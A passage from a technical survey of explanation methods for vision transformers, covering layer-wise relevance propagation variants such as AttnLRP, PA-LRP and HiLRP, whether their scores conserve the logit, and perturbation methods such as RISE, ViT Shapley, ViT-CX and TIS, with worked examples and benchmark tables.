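In November 2026 experiments on transformers by Myana and colleagues, SmoothGrad's maps were steadier and better localised than those of Integrated Gradients, but were a worse guide to what changes the prediction. On ViT-Base, SmoothGrad's maps overlapped with the objects about twice as well (0.115 against 0.054) and changed about a tenth as much when the image changed slightly. But SmoothGrad did worse on insertion (0.37 against 0.54, higher is better) and on deletion (0.80 against 0.65, lower is better). The pattern was the same on EVA-02 and DeiT III. The two methods differ in more than smoothing, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

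Stability measures can also make a method look better than it is. Myana and colleagues proposed a method that spreads each change in the score over the pixels, with weights that stay nearly equal unless some gradients are much larger than others. On ViT-Base, it did about 30 times better than the next-best method on Max-Sensitivity, but only 1.4 times better on a measure that divides the change in the map by the map's size.

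LibraGrad's results are more convincing on faithfulness than DAVE's because LibraGrad does no smoothing and still improves deletion scores on nearly every model. DAVE's averaging clearly helps localisation and removes much of the grid. Researchers could run DAVE with and without the averaging, and compare how each version scores when the most important pixels are deleted first, to test whether averaging also helps faithfulness.

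## Relevance propagation through transformer layers

LibraGrad and DAVE improve gradient maps by treating attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. Researchers working on relevance propagation had already done this in 2022, because they wanted the scores in a heatmap to add up to the logit. In a transformer, the simplest ways of dividing up the logit lose most of it or count parts of it twice.

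### How relevance propagation divides a score

Bach and colleagues designed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to calculate how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's output, according to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019). The method starts with the logit and works back to the image, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.

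If a unit adds two contributions, 3 and 1, and receives a relevance of 4, its inputs receive 3 and 1. If the layers above made less use of the unit and it receives a relevance of only 2, its inputs receive 1.5 and 0.5.

In a linear layer, input $a_j$ contributes $z_{ij} = w_{ij}a_j$ to output $i$, and the contributions add up to $z_i$. The rule is

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_i}\,R_i.$$

For each output, the fractions add up to one, so the layer passes on exactly what it received, apart from any share that goes to a constant bias term. If every layer does this, then

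$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{layer } l} R_j = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{layer } l+1} R_i = f_c(x),$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the logit of the class. This property is conservation, and it gives the scores a unit. If the logit for "dog" is 8 and the scores on the dog's head add up to 2, the method attributes a quarter of the logit to the head. A Grad-CAM map stretched to run from 0 to 1 doesn't support any such reading.

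Dividing by $z_i$ inflates relevance values when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4 give an output of 1, so a relevance of 1 is split into 5 and −4. Over many layers, this fills the map with large values of both signs. The ε-rule adds a tiny number to the denominator, which only prevents division by zero. The γ-rule also gives more weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. With γ = 0.25, the 5 counts as 6.25, the total becomes 2.25, and the inputs receive 2.78 and −1.78. With a very large γ, they receive 1 and 0. All these results conserve relevance, but they would produce different heatmaps.

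### Where transformers break the sum

Layer normalisation is the worst case. A simplified version divides a token by its length. For $x = (3, 4)$ the length is 5 and the result is (0.6, 0.8). Let the score be the first of these numbers, 0.6. Input × Gradient gives

$$3\left(\frac{1}{5} - \frac{9}{125}\right) = 0.384 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4\left(-\frac{12}{125}\right) = -0.384.$$

These add up to zero, because doubling both inputs leaves the score unchanged. Holding the length constant at 5 gives 0.6 and 0, which add up to the score.

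Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out the loss for real layer normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation. With $\delta$ for the small constant that the model adds to the variance, Input × Gradient satisfies

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\delta + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and the common setting $\delta = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the relevance passes through a normalisation layer. In a ViT, residual connections carry relevance around most of these layers, but none bypasses the last one, just before the classifier.

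Attention has the opposite problem, which LibraGrad also corrects, because relevance doubles at its products. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product has a relevance of 2. Treating either factor as constant gives the full 2 to the other, so doing this for both factors produces a total relevance of 4.

The attention weights come from a softmax, whose output has no natural division into contributions from its inputs. If all $N$ input scores are zero, the softmax still outputs $1/N$ for each, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. Ali and colleagues show that Input × Gradient fails to conserve relevance through an attention head whenever the tokens' match with the query is correlated with their content. This is normally the case, because the model computes the match from the content.

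### Rescaling the relevance

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* used LRP only to rank the attention heads of a text model, so it did not propagate relevance back to the input. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf propagated relevance through every layer of a ViT. They proved that the ordinary rule does not conserve relevance for products of two input-dependent factors. They also found that the rule conserves relevance at residual connections but can become unstable there. If a residual connection adds 1,001 and −1,000, a relevance of 1 splits into 1,001 and −1,000, which still sum to 1 but are useless as scores.

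The repair rescales the two branches so that each receives a share of the incoming relevance proportional to the absolute value of its total relevance, here about 0.5 each. When the branches are multiplied, the same step removes the double counting. However, the branch that lowered the output now has positive relevance.

The finished heatmap isn't a division of the logit either. For each layer $b$, the method multiplies the relevance $R_b$ of the attention weights by their gradient, drops negative values and averages over the heads:

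$$\bar A_b = I + \text{mean}_h\big(\nabla A_b \odot R_b\big)^+.$$

The method then multiplies the layers together, as attention rollout does. The resulting map is specific to a class, and the method localised well in Wróbel and colleagues' comparison with DAVE. However, the scores have no unit and only rank patches, even though the method is designed to conserve relevance during propagation.

### Holding attention and normalisation constant

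Ali and colleagues chose a simpler repair. If the attention weights $p_{ij}$ count as constants, attention is a linear layer that mixes tokens, and the ordinary rule applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j).$$

The method also treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant. In code, this takes one stop-gradient instruction at each of these places, followed by standard Input × Gradient. It runs at least as fast as unmodified Input × Gradient because the backward pass computes less.

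The researchers tested the rules on text, molecules and images of handwritten digits cut into small regions, but not on photographs. On the digits, the sums of the Input × Gradient scores were almost anticorrelated with the model's output. With the new rules, the sums closely followed the output, and they attributed the small remaining differences to biases.

The maps also improved, and the insertion score on sentences from film reviews rose from 0.847 to 0.908. The normalisation rule alone reached 0.907 and the attention rule alone 0.855, which fits LibraGrad's finding that normalisation matters most. The gain on the digits was much smaller, from 0.942 to 0.948. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations used LRP rules inside the attention blocks but not for the activation functions of the small networks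 between them.

### AttnLRP's rules for softmax and products

When the attention weights are held constant, the queries and keys receive no relevance, so the map can't show what made one token attend to another. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also propagates relevance to the queries and keys, using separate rules for the matrix product and the softmax.

For a product, they divide the relevance evenly. A weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 each receive half of what arrives at their product. The justification comes from Shapley values with zero as the reference. The product vanishes if either factor is zero, so both are equally indispensable. For output $O = AV$, the attention weight $A_{ji}$ receives

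$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}.$$

For the softmax, they approximate the function by its slope at the current scores, a first-order Taylor expansion. If $x_i$ is a score, $s_i$ the resulting weight and $R_i$ the relevance that arrived at that weight, the score receives

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big).$$

Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the larger weight and none at the smaller one, the scores receive 0.24 and 0. The other 0.76 goes to a bias term and never reaches the image. Awkwardly, the formula gives scores of 12 and 10 relevances of 1.43 and −1.19, even though they produce the same weights as 2 and 0.

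Achtibat and colleagues let the bias absorb relevance to avoid dividing by zero. Earlier versions of LRP returned all of the relevance to the scores, which can assign relevance to a score of exactly zero, and the next step then divides by that score. In an example with the language model LLaMA 2, relevance stayed between about −4 and 4 under their rule, but reached $10^{15}$ under two versions that strictly enforced conservation, and the maps from those two versions looked like random noise.

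Achtibat and colleagues also found that the ε-rule gave noisy maps on vision transformers, so they applied the γ-rule to most linear layers. They tested the explanations on 3,200 ImageNet photographs by setting pixels to zero, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. The table gives the area between the two resulting logit curves, and a larger area is better. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by hiding parts of the image about 2,000 times.

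| Method | ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | ViT-Large, 16-pixel patches | ViT-Large, 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Generic method of Chefer and colleagues | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| Attention held constant, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
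| Attention held constant, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

AttnLRP came first on all three models, but the softmax rule contributes little to its lead. With attention held constant, switching from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raised the score on ViT-Base by 3.53. Replacing the constant attention with AttnLRP's own rules added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues say the difference is minimal for standard vision transformers and recommend bypassing the softmax there if speed matters. Their attention rules help more on language models. On Wikipedia text, these rules raised LLaMA 2's score from 7.85 to 9.49, and extending the even split to products elsewhere in the network raised it to 10.93.

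The size of the γ-rule's gain calls for some caution because Achtibat and colleagues chose the rule for each type of layer, and the value of γ, by searching for the settings that did best in this kind of pixel test. They tuned several of the competing methods too, but Input × Gradient has no settings to tune. They also warn that other models may need other values.

### Relevance for position

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, identified another leak. The token that enters the first layer of a ViT is the sum of a patch vector $E_i$ and a position vector $P_i$, so the relevance that reaches this sum belongs partly to each. Earlier methods pass on the patch's share and drop the rest. If the patch contributes 3 to a number and the position 1, a quarter of its relevance disappears. Their method, PA-LRP, keeps it, with

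$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon},$$

where $z_i$ is the sum that enters the first layer.

Many newer models, including SAM 3's predecessor SAM 2, instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. PA-LRP collects relevance for these rotations separately in each layer. This requires relevance to reach the queries and keys, so it builds on AttnLRP's softmax rule and can't work with attention held constant. To draw the final map, PA-LRP adds up only the positive values, so the final scores don't generally sum to the logit, even where the propagation rules conserve relevance.

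The vision tests compared AttnLRP with PA-LRP for the predicted class on three sizes of DeiT, which has learned position vectors. The researchers measured accuracy as they masked pixels in order of relevance, and how well each relevance map overlapped with the object's outline.

| DeiT size | Least relevant pixels first (higher is better) | Most relevant pixels first (lower is better) | Overlap with the object, % |
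|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.2 → 55.0 | 10.8 → 9.9 | 50.1 → 51.4 |
| Small | 50.7 → 53.5 | 10.5 → 9.1 | 50.0 → 51.7 |
| Tiny | 43.8 → 50.1 | 2.8 → 3.6 | 52.9 → 55.9 |

Bakish and colleagues repeated the masking tests with maps for the labelled class. Across both sets, PA-LRP did better in all six comparisons that removed the least relevant pixels first, but worse in three of the six that removed the most relevant first. Its maps seem more reliable for identifying dispensable background than for identifying the decisive patches.

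Maps made only from position relevance looked about as good as AttnLRP's and covered objects more completely. Bakish and colleagues suggest that position relevance captures structure and broader regions, but it may partly reflect where objects usually are. The position vectors are the same for every photograph, and a fixed preference for the middle would help on centred objects, as the central-blob control shows. Position relevance does depend on the image, so the usual location of objects can't be the whole explanation. Testing photographs with off-centre objects would be a useful check.

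### HiLRP and hierarchical transformers

None of these rules covers the steps that merge tokens or condense keys and values. In their August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues treated AttnLRP as undefined on hierarchical and linear-attention models. Their HiLRP method is meant to close this gap. It starts from the observation that these models use the same few kinds of operations in different arrangements.

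| Type of operation | Examples | HiLRP's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value projections; convolutions; patch merging | Divide relevance by contribution, using the γ-rule |
| Product of two input-dependent factors | Attention weights times values | Hold the attention weights constant and send all relevance to the values |
| Normalisation or gate | Layer normalisation, softmax, the denominator in linear attention | Hold the divisor or gate constant |
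| Rearrangement | Cutting into windows, shifting windows, splitting into heads | Copy each relevance back to where the number came from |

If every step preserves the total relevance, so does any chain of steps. A new architecture made of these four types therefore needs only a label for each module, with no new mathematics. A model that mixes tokens differently, such as a state-space model, would need one more rule. Before HiLRP, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) also aimed to make LRP independent of particular architectures. It propagates relevance from node to node directly on the computation graph that deep-learning software builds when it runs a model.

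Patch merging shows how HiLRP's reduction works. Swin takes four neighbouring tokens of $d$ numbers each, joins them into one vector of $4d$ numbers, normalises it, and multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$. Leaving out the normalisation, the merged token is

$$y = W\,[a^{(1)};\,a^{(2)};\,a^{(3)};\,a^{(4)}].$$

The joining step only rearranges numbers, and the multiplication is an ordinary linear layer. If the four tokens contribute 4, 2, 1 and 1 to an output whose relevance is 4, they receive 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 (ignoring γ), and each share goes back to its token's position on the finer grid. PVT condenses its keys and values with a convolution, which is also a linear map over a neighbourhood of tokens. Where neighbourhoods overlap, a token's relevance is the sum of its shares from several outputs.

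HiLRP checks every normalisation layer and stops if it finds one without a propagation rule. If even one layer lacks a rule, the relevance of each token drops to exactly zero, and the program raises no error. This can easily happen because a widely used model library defines variants of these layers that a general patch misses.

Nishankar and colleagues tested what happens without the new rules by running AttnLRP on five such models, using plain gradients wherever AttnLRP had no rule. The table gives the Pointing Game score and the sum of the pixel scores divided by the logit, for 100 photographs. This ratio would be 1 if the pixel scores added up exactly to the logit.

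| Backbone | AttnLRP: Pointing Game | AttnLRP: sum | HiLRP: Pointing Game | HiLRP: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVTv2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

AttnLRP's sums are badly wrong on every backbone, yet its highest point usually falls on the object. On Swin, where its sum is three times the logit, it scores slightly higher than HiLRP. The small example with (3, 4) shows how this can happen. Input × Gradient gave 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero, but the right input still got the higher score. Checking these maps only for localisation would therefore not reveal the fault.

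HiLRP does well on other tests, with its largest advantage on EfficientViT-B2, where Grad-CAM fails. Its correlation with Shapley values there was 0.42, against 0.32 for SmoothGrad, the next best method tested. HiLRP's maps also moved with the image when the researchers shifted photographs by whole windows on a small Swin. The maps before and after the shift had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. Each map requires one forward and one backward pass.

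### How far HiLRP keeps its own promise

As a fraction of the logit, HiLRP's pixel scores sum to much more than zero but not close to 1. On EfficientViT-B1, they account for 13% of the logit. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that HiLRP conserves relevance almost perfectly in the operations between tokens, which they checked in a high-precision reference implementation, but only approximately at the pixels. Users look at the pixel scores, and on most of these models those still can't be read as shares of the logit.

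The paper attributes the loss of relevance to the γ-rule in the patch embedding and in the convolutions that some models apply first. This explanation is incomplete, because the paper's γ-rule distributes all the relevance it receives, whatever the value of γ, unless a denominator is close to zero. Biases could take some of the relevance. The paper also reports that its default setting leaves the relevance on EfficientViT-B2 somewhat inflated, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.35 in its table.

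Like AttnLRP, HiLRP depends on γ. Nishankar and colleagues use 0.25 everywhere except in EfficientViT's convolutions, which need 0.05. γ changes only the look of the map on Swin and PVTv2, but on EfficientViT-B2 it also changes the relevance sum, and the relevance grows sharply when γ is near zero. Localisation depends on γ on every model, with no theoretical reason to prefer one value. The printed formula may add to the problem because it boosts positive weights instead of positive contributions. The two are equivalent when all features are positive, but transformer features can be negative, in which case the rule boosts evidence against the output.

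On the plain ViT-Base, HiLRP scored only 0.70 on the Pointing Game, not far above what a random point would score. Grad-CAM scored 0.93 and AttnLRP 0.78. The researchers suggest that HiLRP scored low because global attention spreads relevance over the image. But it scored 0.90 on DeiT-Base, which has the same basic design, so differences in training may matter more. The paper describes HiLRP as having the smallest spread across transformers, but its scores range from 0.70 to 0.98, which is wider than the range of 0.78 to 0.98 for AttnLRP, the supposedly broken method.

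HiLRP is therefore most useful for hierarchical and linear-attention models, and there is little reason to prefer it on a standard ViT. MobileViTv2 is a further exception because it normalises over the entire feature map. Nishankar and colleagues tried holding the average constant in that step, but this made localisation worse without improving the sum.

### Conservation against sharpness

HiLRP holds attention constant because Nishankar and colleagues found in an experiment that this preserved 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 under AttnLRP's softmax rule. On ViT-Base, AttnLRP's rule localised better but more than doubled the error in the relevance sum. They conclude that the rule produces a contrast-enhanced map rather than a true division of the logit.

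Achtibat and colleagues would dispute the conclusion more than the measurement. They acknowledge that the softmax's bias term absorbs relevance, but they count biases as extra hidden units, so they consider this relevance "preserved, rather than lost". This accounting is consistent, but relevance that ends up in a bias inside layer 7 doesn't appear in the heatmap, and the remaining scores don't add up to the logit. Strictly, AttnLRP's claim to conserve relevance applies to its rule for products, not to the finished heatmap.

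Holding attention constant keeps more of the relevance (0.82) because it never sends any to the queries and keys. It therefore divides up the output of a simplified network whose attention weights are fixed at their values for this image. As in LibraGrad and DAVE, a patch that affects the output only through the attention weights gets no credit, and this omission can't be detected from the sum.

In Achtibat and colleagues' pixel tests, AttnLRP's rule scored slightly higher than holding attention constant on all three vision transformers, although it loses more relevance. The choice of rule therefore hardly affects measured faithfulness on a standard ViT. Holding attention constant seems the better default for that model because it is simpler, takes less computation and keeps the total relevance closer to the logit. AttnLRP's rule is worth the extra effort for someone who wants to know why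 a token received attention.

### Whether a conserved map is a faithful one

Conservation fixes only the total relevance, not how it is distributed. A map that spreads the logit evenly over all pixels conserves relevance, and so does one that puts the whole logit on the top left pixel. Even sensible methods can distribute the same total differently, as the example with $x = (3, 4)$ and a score of 0.6 shows. The table adds two more ways of scoring the inputs in that example. Both remove an input by setting it to zero, and both count the score as zero when all inputs are removed.

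| Method | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| LRP with the length held constant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Change in the score when the input is removed | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Removing the second input would raise the score from 0.6 to 1, because the first input would then be divided only by its own length. LRP still gives the second input zero relevance, since it affects the score only through the divisor, which the rule holds constant. Input × Gradient gets the sum completely wrong but comes close to the true effect of removing the second input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this kind of mismatch between LRP scores and the effect of removing one input at a time.

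The experiments with γ support the same conclusion. With attention held constant, the ε-rule scored 2.53 on ViT-Base and the γ-rule scored 6.06. Both rules pass on essentially all the relevance that reaches a linear layer, so something other than conservation must account for the difference, most likely the noise that the γ-rule suppresses.

Methods that restore conservation have often produced better maps. Ali and colleagues' combined rules beat plain Input × Gradient on all nine of their datasets, in both of their tests. LibraGrad's corrections, which also aim to restore conservation, improved deletion scores on nearly every model. The correct total may not explain these gains, because the same changes also remove noisy terms from the gradient. HiLRP could have provided a cleaner test, but its main comparison with Shapley values includes Grad-CAM and three gradient methods and leaves out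 AttnLRP, so it doesn't show whether a map with the right sum agrees better with the model's behaviour than one that sums to zero.

Conservation is more convincing as a check for faults. The check only requires adding up the relevance scores, with no labelled data. If the sum is zero or three times the logit, some layer lacks a proper propagation rule. Localisation scores did not detect this fault on any of the five backbones. A sum close to the logit only means that this fault is absent.

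Auditors already use these maps on large backbones. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a DINOv3 model fine-tuned to recognise individual gorillas in camera-trap pictures. They trained a simple classifier to read a gorilla's sex from the model's features, then traced its predictions back to the pixels using AttnLRP with attention held constant. Much of the relevance fell on the face and body, but in pictures of females nursing an infant, some fell on the infant. This is a plausible shortcut, since an adult with a nursing infant is female, but it would fail on a male photographed next to a young animal. Nolting and colleagues rightly call it only a potential shortcut, because a heatmap alone is not enough to confirm it. Confirming it would require removing the infant from the picture and checking whether the prediction changes.

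## Explanations by hiding parts of the image

Some explanation methods work entirely by changing the input and running the model again, for example after removing the infant from the gorilla picture. They hide parts of an image, record how the output changes, and turn the results into a heatmap. Because these methods need only the model's output, they work with any architecture.

### Occlusion, LIME and RISE

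Occlusion slides a blank square across the image and records how far the class score falls at each position. LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels. It then hides random combinations of these, usually by painting them one colour, and fits a linear model that predicts the class score based on which superpixels are still visible. Each superpixel's coefficient becomes its score in the heatmap.

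Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid superpixels because these may not match the regions that matter to the model. RISE draws a small random grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it with soft edges, shifts it by a random amount, and multiplies the image by the result. After $N$ such masks $M_n$, the score of pixel $p$ for a class score $f$ is

$$S(p) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\,M_n(p).$$

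*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes many methods of this kind in one framework, interprets a pixel's RISE score as the mean prediction when that pixel is included. Even an irrelevant pixel therefore gets a positive score, so only the differences between pixels' scores are informative. In one example, a ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and RISE traced the "cow" score to the one black sheep.

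### Dropping tokens instead of painting over pixels

A convolutional network needs a complete image, so these methods have to replace hidden pixels with something. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the side effects. When they blacked out random 16 by 16 patches, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which the pattern of black squares resembles. Once a quarter of the image was hidden, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones.

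A standard vision transformer can skip the hidden patches. When Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for these patches from a small ViT, the model mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

Dropping tokens instead of filling regions with a colour made a large difference to LIME. On the ResNet-50, LIME maps made with different fill colours agreed barely more than random maps would. Blacking out the regions that the model's own LIME map scored highest changed its predictions no faster than using a random map. On the ViT, predictions changed fastest when the researchers used the model's own map, followed by the map of an otherwise identical ViT trained from a different random start. The ViT's maps also agreed perfectly across colours, but only because dropping tokens involves no colour.

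The comparison changes both the architecture and the way of hiding patches. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) suggests that the model matters too. When half of the image content was removed by setting pixels to zero instead of dropping tokens, DeiT-S, a small standard vision transformer, still classified 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 0.1% for a ResNet-50. Training also matters, since Jain and colleagues' ResNet-50 became much more stable after they retrained it on images with half the patches missing.

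Partial images are still unfamiliar to a model that has only seen whole ones, even when the hidden tokens are dropped. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) blocked all attention to the hidden tokens, which has much the same effect as dropping them. A ViT-Base's predictions stayed close to those for the full image when less than a quarter of the patches were hidden, but drifted as more were hidden. Fine-tuning the model on partial images fixed most of this, and setting the hidden patches to zero then worked as well as blocking attention. Jain and colleagues' earlier conclusion that a ViT needs no retraining for such experiments therefore seems too optimistic when most of the image is hidden.

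### When one part can replace another

Hiding one part of an image at a time also shows very little if the model is so robust to hidden patches that it can do without almost any single part.

Suppose a model recognises a cat by its eyes. Its score is 0.9 with both eyes visible, 0.85 with only one visible, and 0.1 with neither. Hiding either eye alone lowers the score by 0.05, so a method that hides one part at a time assigns the eyes a total of 0.1, although together they raise the score by 0.8.

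Methods that hide random combinations of patches do better. If RISE shows each eye half of the time, the average score is 0.875 when the left eye is visible and 0.675 when an irrelevant patch is visible, a difference of 0.2. A LIME-style linear model, fitted with equal weight on all four combinations of visible and hidden eyes, gives each eye a coefficient of 0.4.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's profit among its players. The players here are the $d$ patches, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the patches in the set $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of patch $i$ is

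$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Big).$$

This is the average change in the score when patch $i$ appears, over all possible orders of the patches. The left eye raises the score from 0.1 to 0.85 if it appears first and from 0.85 to 0.9 if it appears second, so its value is the average of 0.75 and 0.05, which is 0.4. The right eye also gets 0.4, and the two values add up to 0.8, the full increase from 0.1 to 0.9.

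Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score with every patch visible and the score with none visible. Patches that contribute equally get equal values, and a patch that never changes the score gets zero. But 196 patches have $2^{196}$ subsets, or about $10^{59}$, which is too many to evaluate. Sampling subsets makes the computation manageable but still slow. Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP, which works this way, needed more than 100,000 runs of a ViT to converge for one image.

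### A network that estimates Shapley values

Covert and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate the values in a single run. They call the method ViT Shapley. Exact Shapley values would be the obvious training labels, but training on exact labels is often infeasible, as Covert, Kim and colleagues later noted in *Stochastic Amortization*. ViT Shapley needs no such labels. For an image $x$ and a class $y$, the explainer network outputs one number $\phi_i$ per patch, and training minimises

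$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2\Big] \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = v(\text{all}) - v(\varnothing).$$

The numbers for any visible patches should add up, as closely as possible, to what those patches contribute together. The distribution of the random subsets $S$ favours very small and very large ones. In the cat example, either eye alone contributes 0.75, but the two numbers must add up to 0.8. The squared error is smallest when each eye gets 0.4, which is its Shapley value. Covert and colleagues proved that the Shapley values minimise the error in general, and that the explainer's error shrinks to zero as the loss approaches its minimum.

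The explainer is itself a vision transformer, fine-tuned from an existing one. The table gives some of the results on ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) and MURA (bone X-rays). The correlation columns show Faithfulness Correlation, computed over random sets of patches.

| Method | ImageNette: deletion (lower is better) | ImageNette: correlation | MURA: deletion | MURA: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
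| Random map | 0.951 | – | 0.847 | – |
| Removing one patch at a time | 0.917 | 0.140 | 0.694 | 0.308 |
| Attention rollout | 0.880 | 0.704 | 0.692 | 0.618 |
| RISE | 0.860 | 0.704 | 0.573 | 0.618 |
| Relevance method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.779 | 0.705 | 0.551 | 0.646 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.711 | 0.307 | 0.707 |

On ImageNette, removing one patch at a time produced maps barely better than a random one, as the cat example suggests. ViT Shapley had the best deletion scores by a wide margin, especially on the X-rays. In a separate check, its estimates were as accurate as those from about 120,000 KernelSHAP runs.

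The correlations are weaker evidence, because the random sets range from very small to very large, and any heatmap without negative scores gives large sets a high total. The measure may therefore mostly reflect the number of patches in a set, which would explain why rollout does almost as well as ViT Shapley on ImageNette. Scores for incorrect classes tend to fall as more of the object appears. For these classes, several of the older methods had correlations near −0.68, while ViT Shapley had a correlation of 0.67, so it does seem to distinguish between classes.

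Another concern is that the deletion test favours ViT Shapley, because it uses the same fine-tuned classifier that defines the Shapley values. ViT Shapley kept its lead with a separately trained classifier, but several older methods did better at deletion when Covert and colleagues retrained a classifier on the masked images. They attribute this to the shape of the removed area, which can reveal the object. When they retrained without position vectors, ViT Shapley led again for small numbers of removed patches.

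### Masks made from the model's own features

Random masks are inefficient because most of them cut across objects. *ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) takes masks from the model instead. Each patch token in ViT-Base has 768 numbers, and the values of any one of these across all patches form a 14 by 14 map. ViT-CX enlarges these maps and uses them as masks. It usually takes them from the last block, where the patch tokens no longer affect the class score. This isn't a problem, because the maps only determine which regions to test, and the model's scores on the masked images show how much each region matters. Many of the maps are nearly identical, so ViT-CX clusters them, which leaves about 63 masks on average.

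The masks caused an unexpected problem on a photograph of a goldfish. One mask blacked out the fish and left the background, yet the model still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973, apparently because the black area had the shape of a goldfish. ViT-CX therefore adds noise $\epsilon$ to the hidden areas and corrects for the noise's own effect:

$$s = f(x \odot M + \epsilon) + \big[f(x) - f(x + \epsilon)\big].$$

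For this mask, the score fell to 0.005 + (0.998 − 0.991) = 0.012. A mask that preserved the fish kept a score of 0.993.

ViT-CX also corrects for redundancy. In 21% of ImageNet photographs, the masked images had an average score above 0.9, so almost any part of the picture was enough for a high score. If every mask scores 0.95, a pixel that 40 masks leave visible has a total of 38 and a pixel that ten leave visible has a total of 9.5, whatever they show. ViT-CX divides each total by how often the pixel was visible, which gives both pixels the same score.

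On a DeiT-Base, ViT-CX scored 87% on the Pointing Game. Its score fell to 78% without the noise, 74% without the coverage correction, and 68% without either. On Swin, it scored 92%, compared with 88% for Grad-CAM. The coverage correction only keeps the layout of the masks from determining the map. Unlike Shapley values, it doesn't divide credit among interchangeable parts.

In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues combine masks of this kind with token dropping, which avoids creating silhouettes in a fill colour. Their method, TIS, collects features from every layer and clusters them into 1,024 maps. For each map, it keeps the 98 tokens with the highest values, drops the other 98 before the first attention layer, and runs the model. A patch's score is the average class probability over the runs that included it.

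On DeiT-Base, with deleted pixels replaced by the image mean, TIS had an insertion score minus deletion score of 0.42, compared with 0.31 for ViT-CX and 0.30 for RISE. These tests painted over pixels, which is not how TIS hides parts of an image, so the hiding method gave TIS no advantage. Integrated Gradients had a slightly better deletion score than TIS, but that doesn't mean its explanations were better. In an example with a bird, it achieved its score by removing scattered pixels while the bird stayed clearly visible.

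TIS maps can mislead when they explain a class to which the model assigns a very low probability. In one image, the model gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998, but the dataset's label was "kite". The map for "kite" highlighted the background instead of the bird, because hiding the bird lowers the score for "bald eagle" and the softmax then raises the probabilities of the other classes. Using scores from before the softmax moved the highlight to the bird, but made the maps less specific to a class.

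TIS does not work directly on Swin. It also always hides half of the image, and Covert and colleagues saw an ordinary ViT's predictions begin to drift when only a quarter was hidden.

### Learning or searching for the smallest sufficient part

A method can look for a small part of the image that preserves the prediction, instead of scoring every patch. Barkan, Asher and colleagues (*Learning to Explain*, 2023) train an explainer network to produce such a mask. Its loss has one term for keeping the prediction and another for hiding as much of the image as possible. They first train the network on 1,000 photographs, one per class, and then fine-tune it for up to 25 steps on each image it explains. The method needs gradients through the explained model, so it can't work with an interface that returns only predictions.

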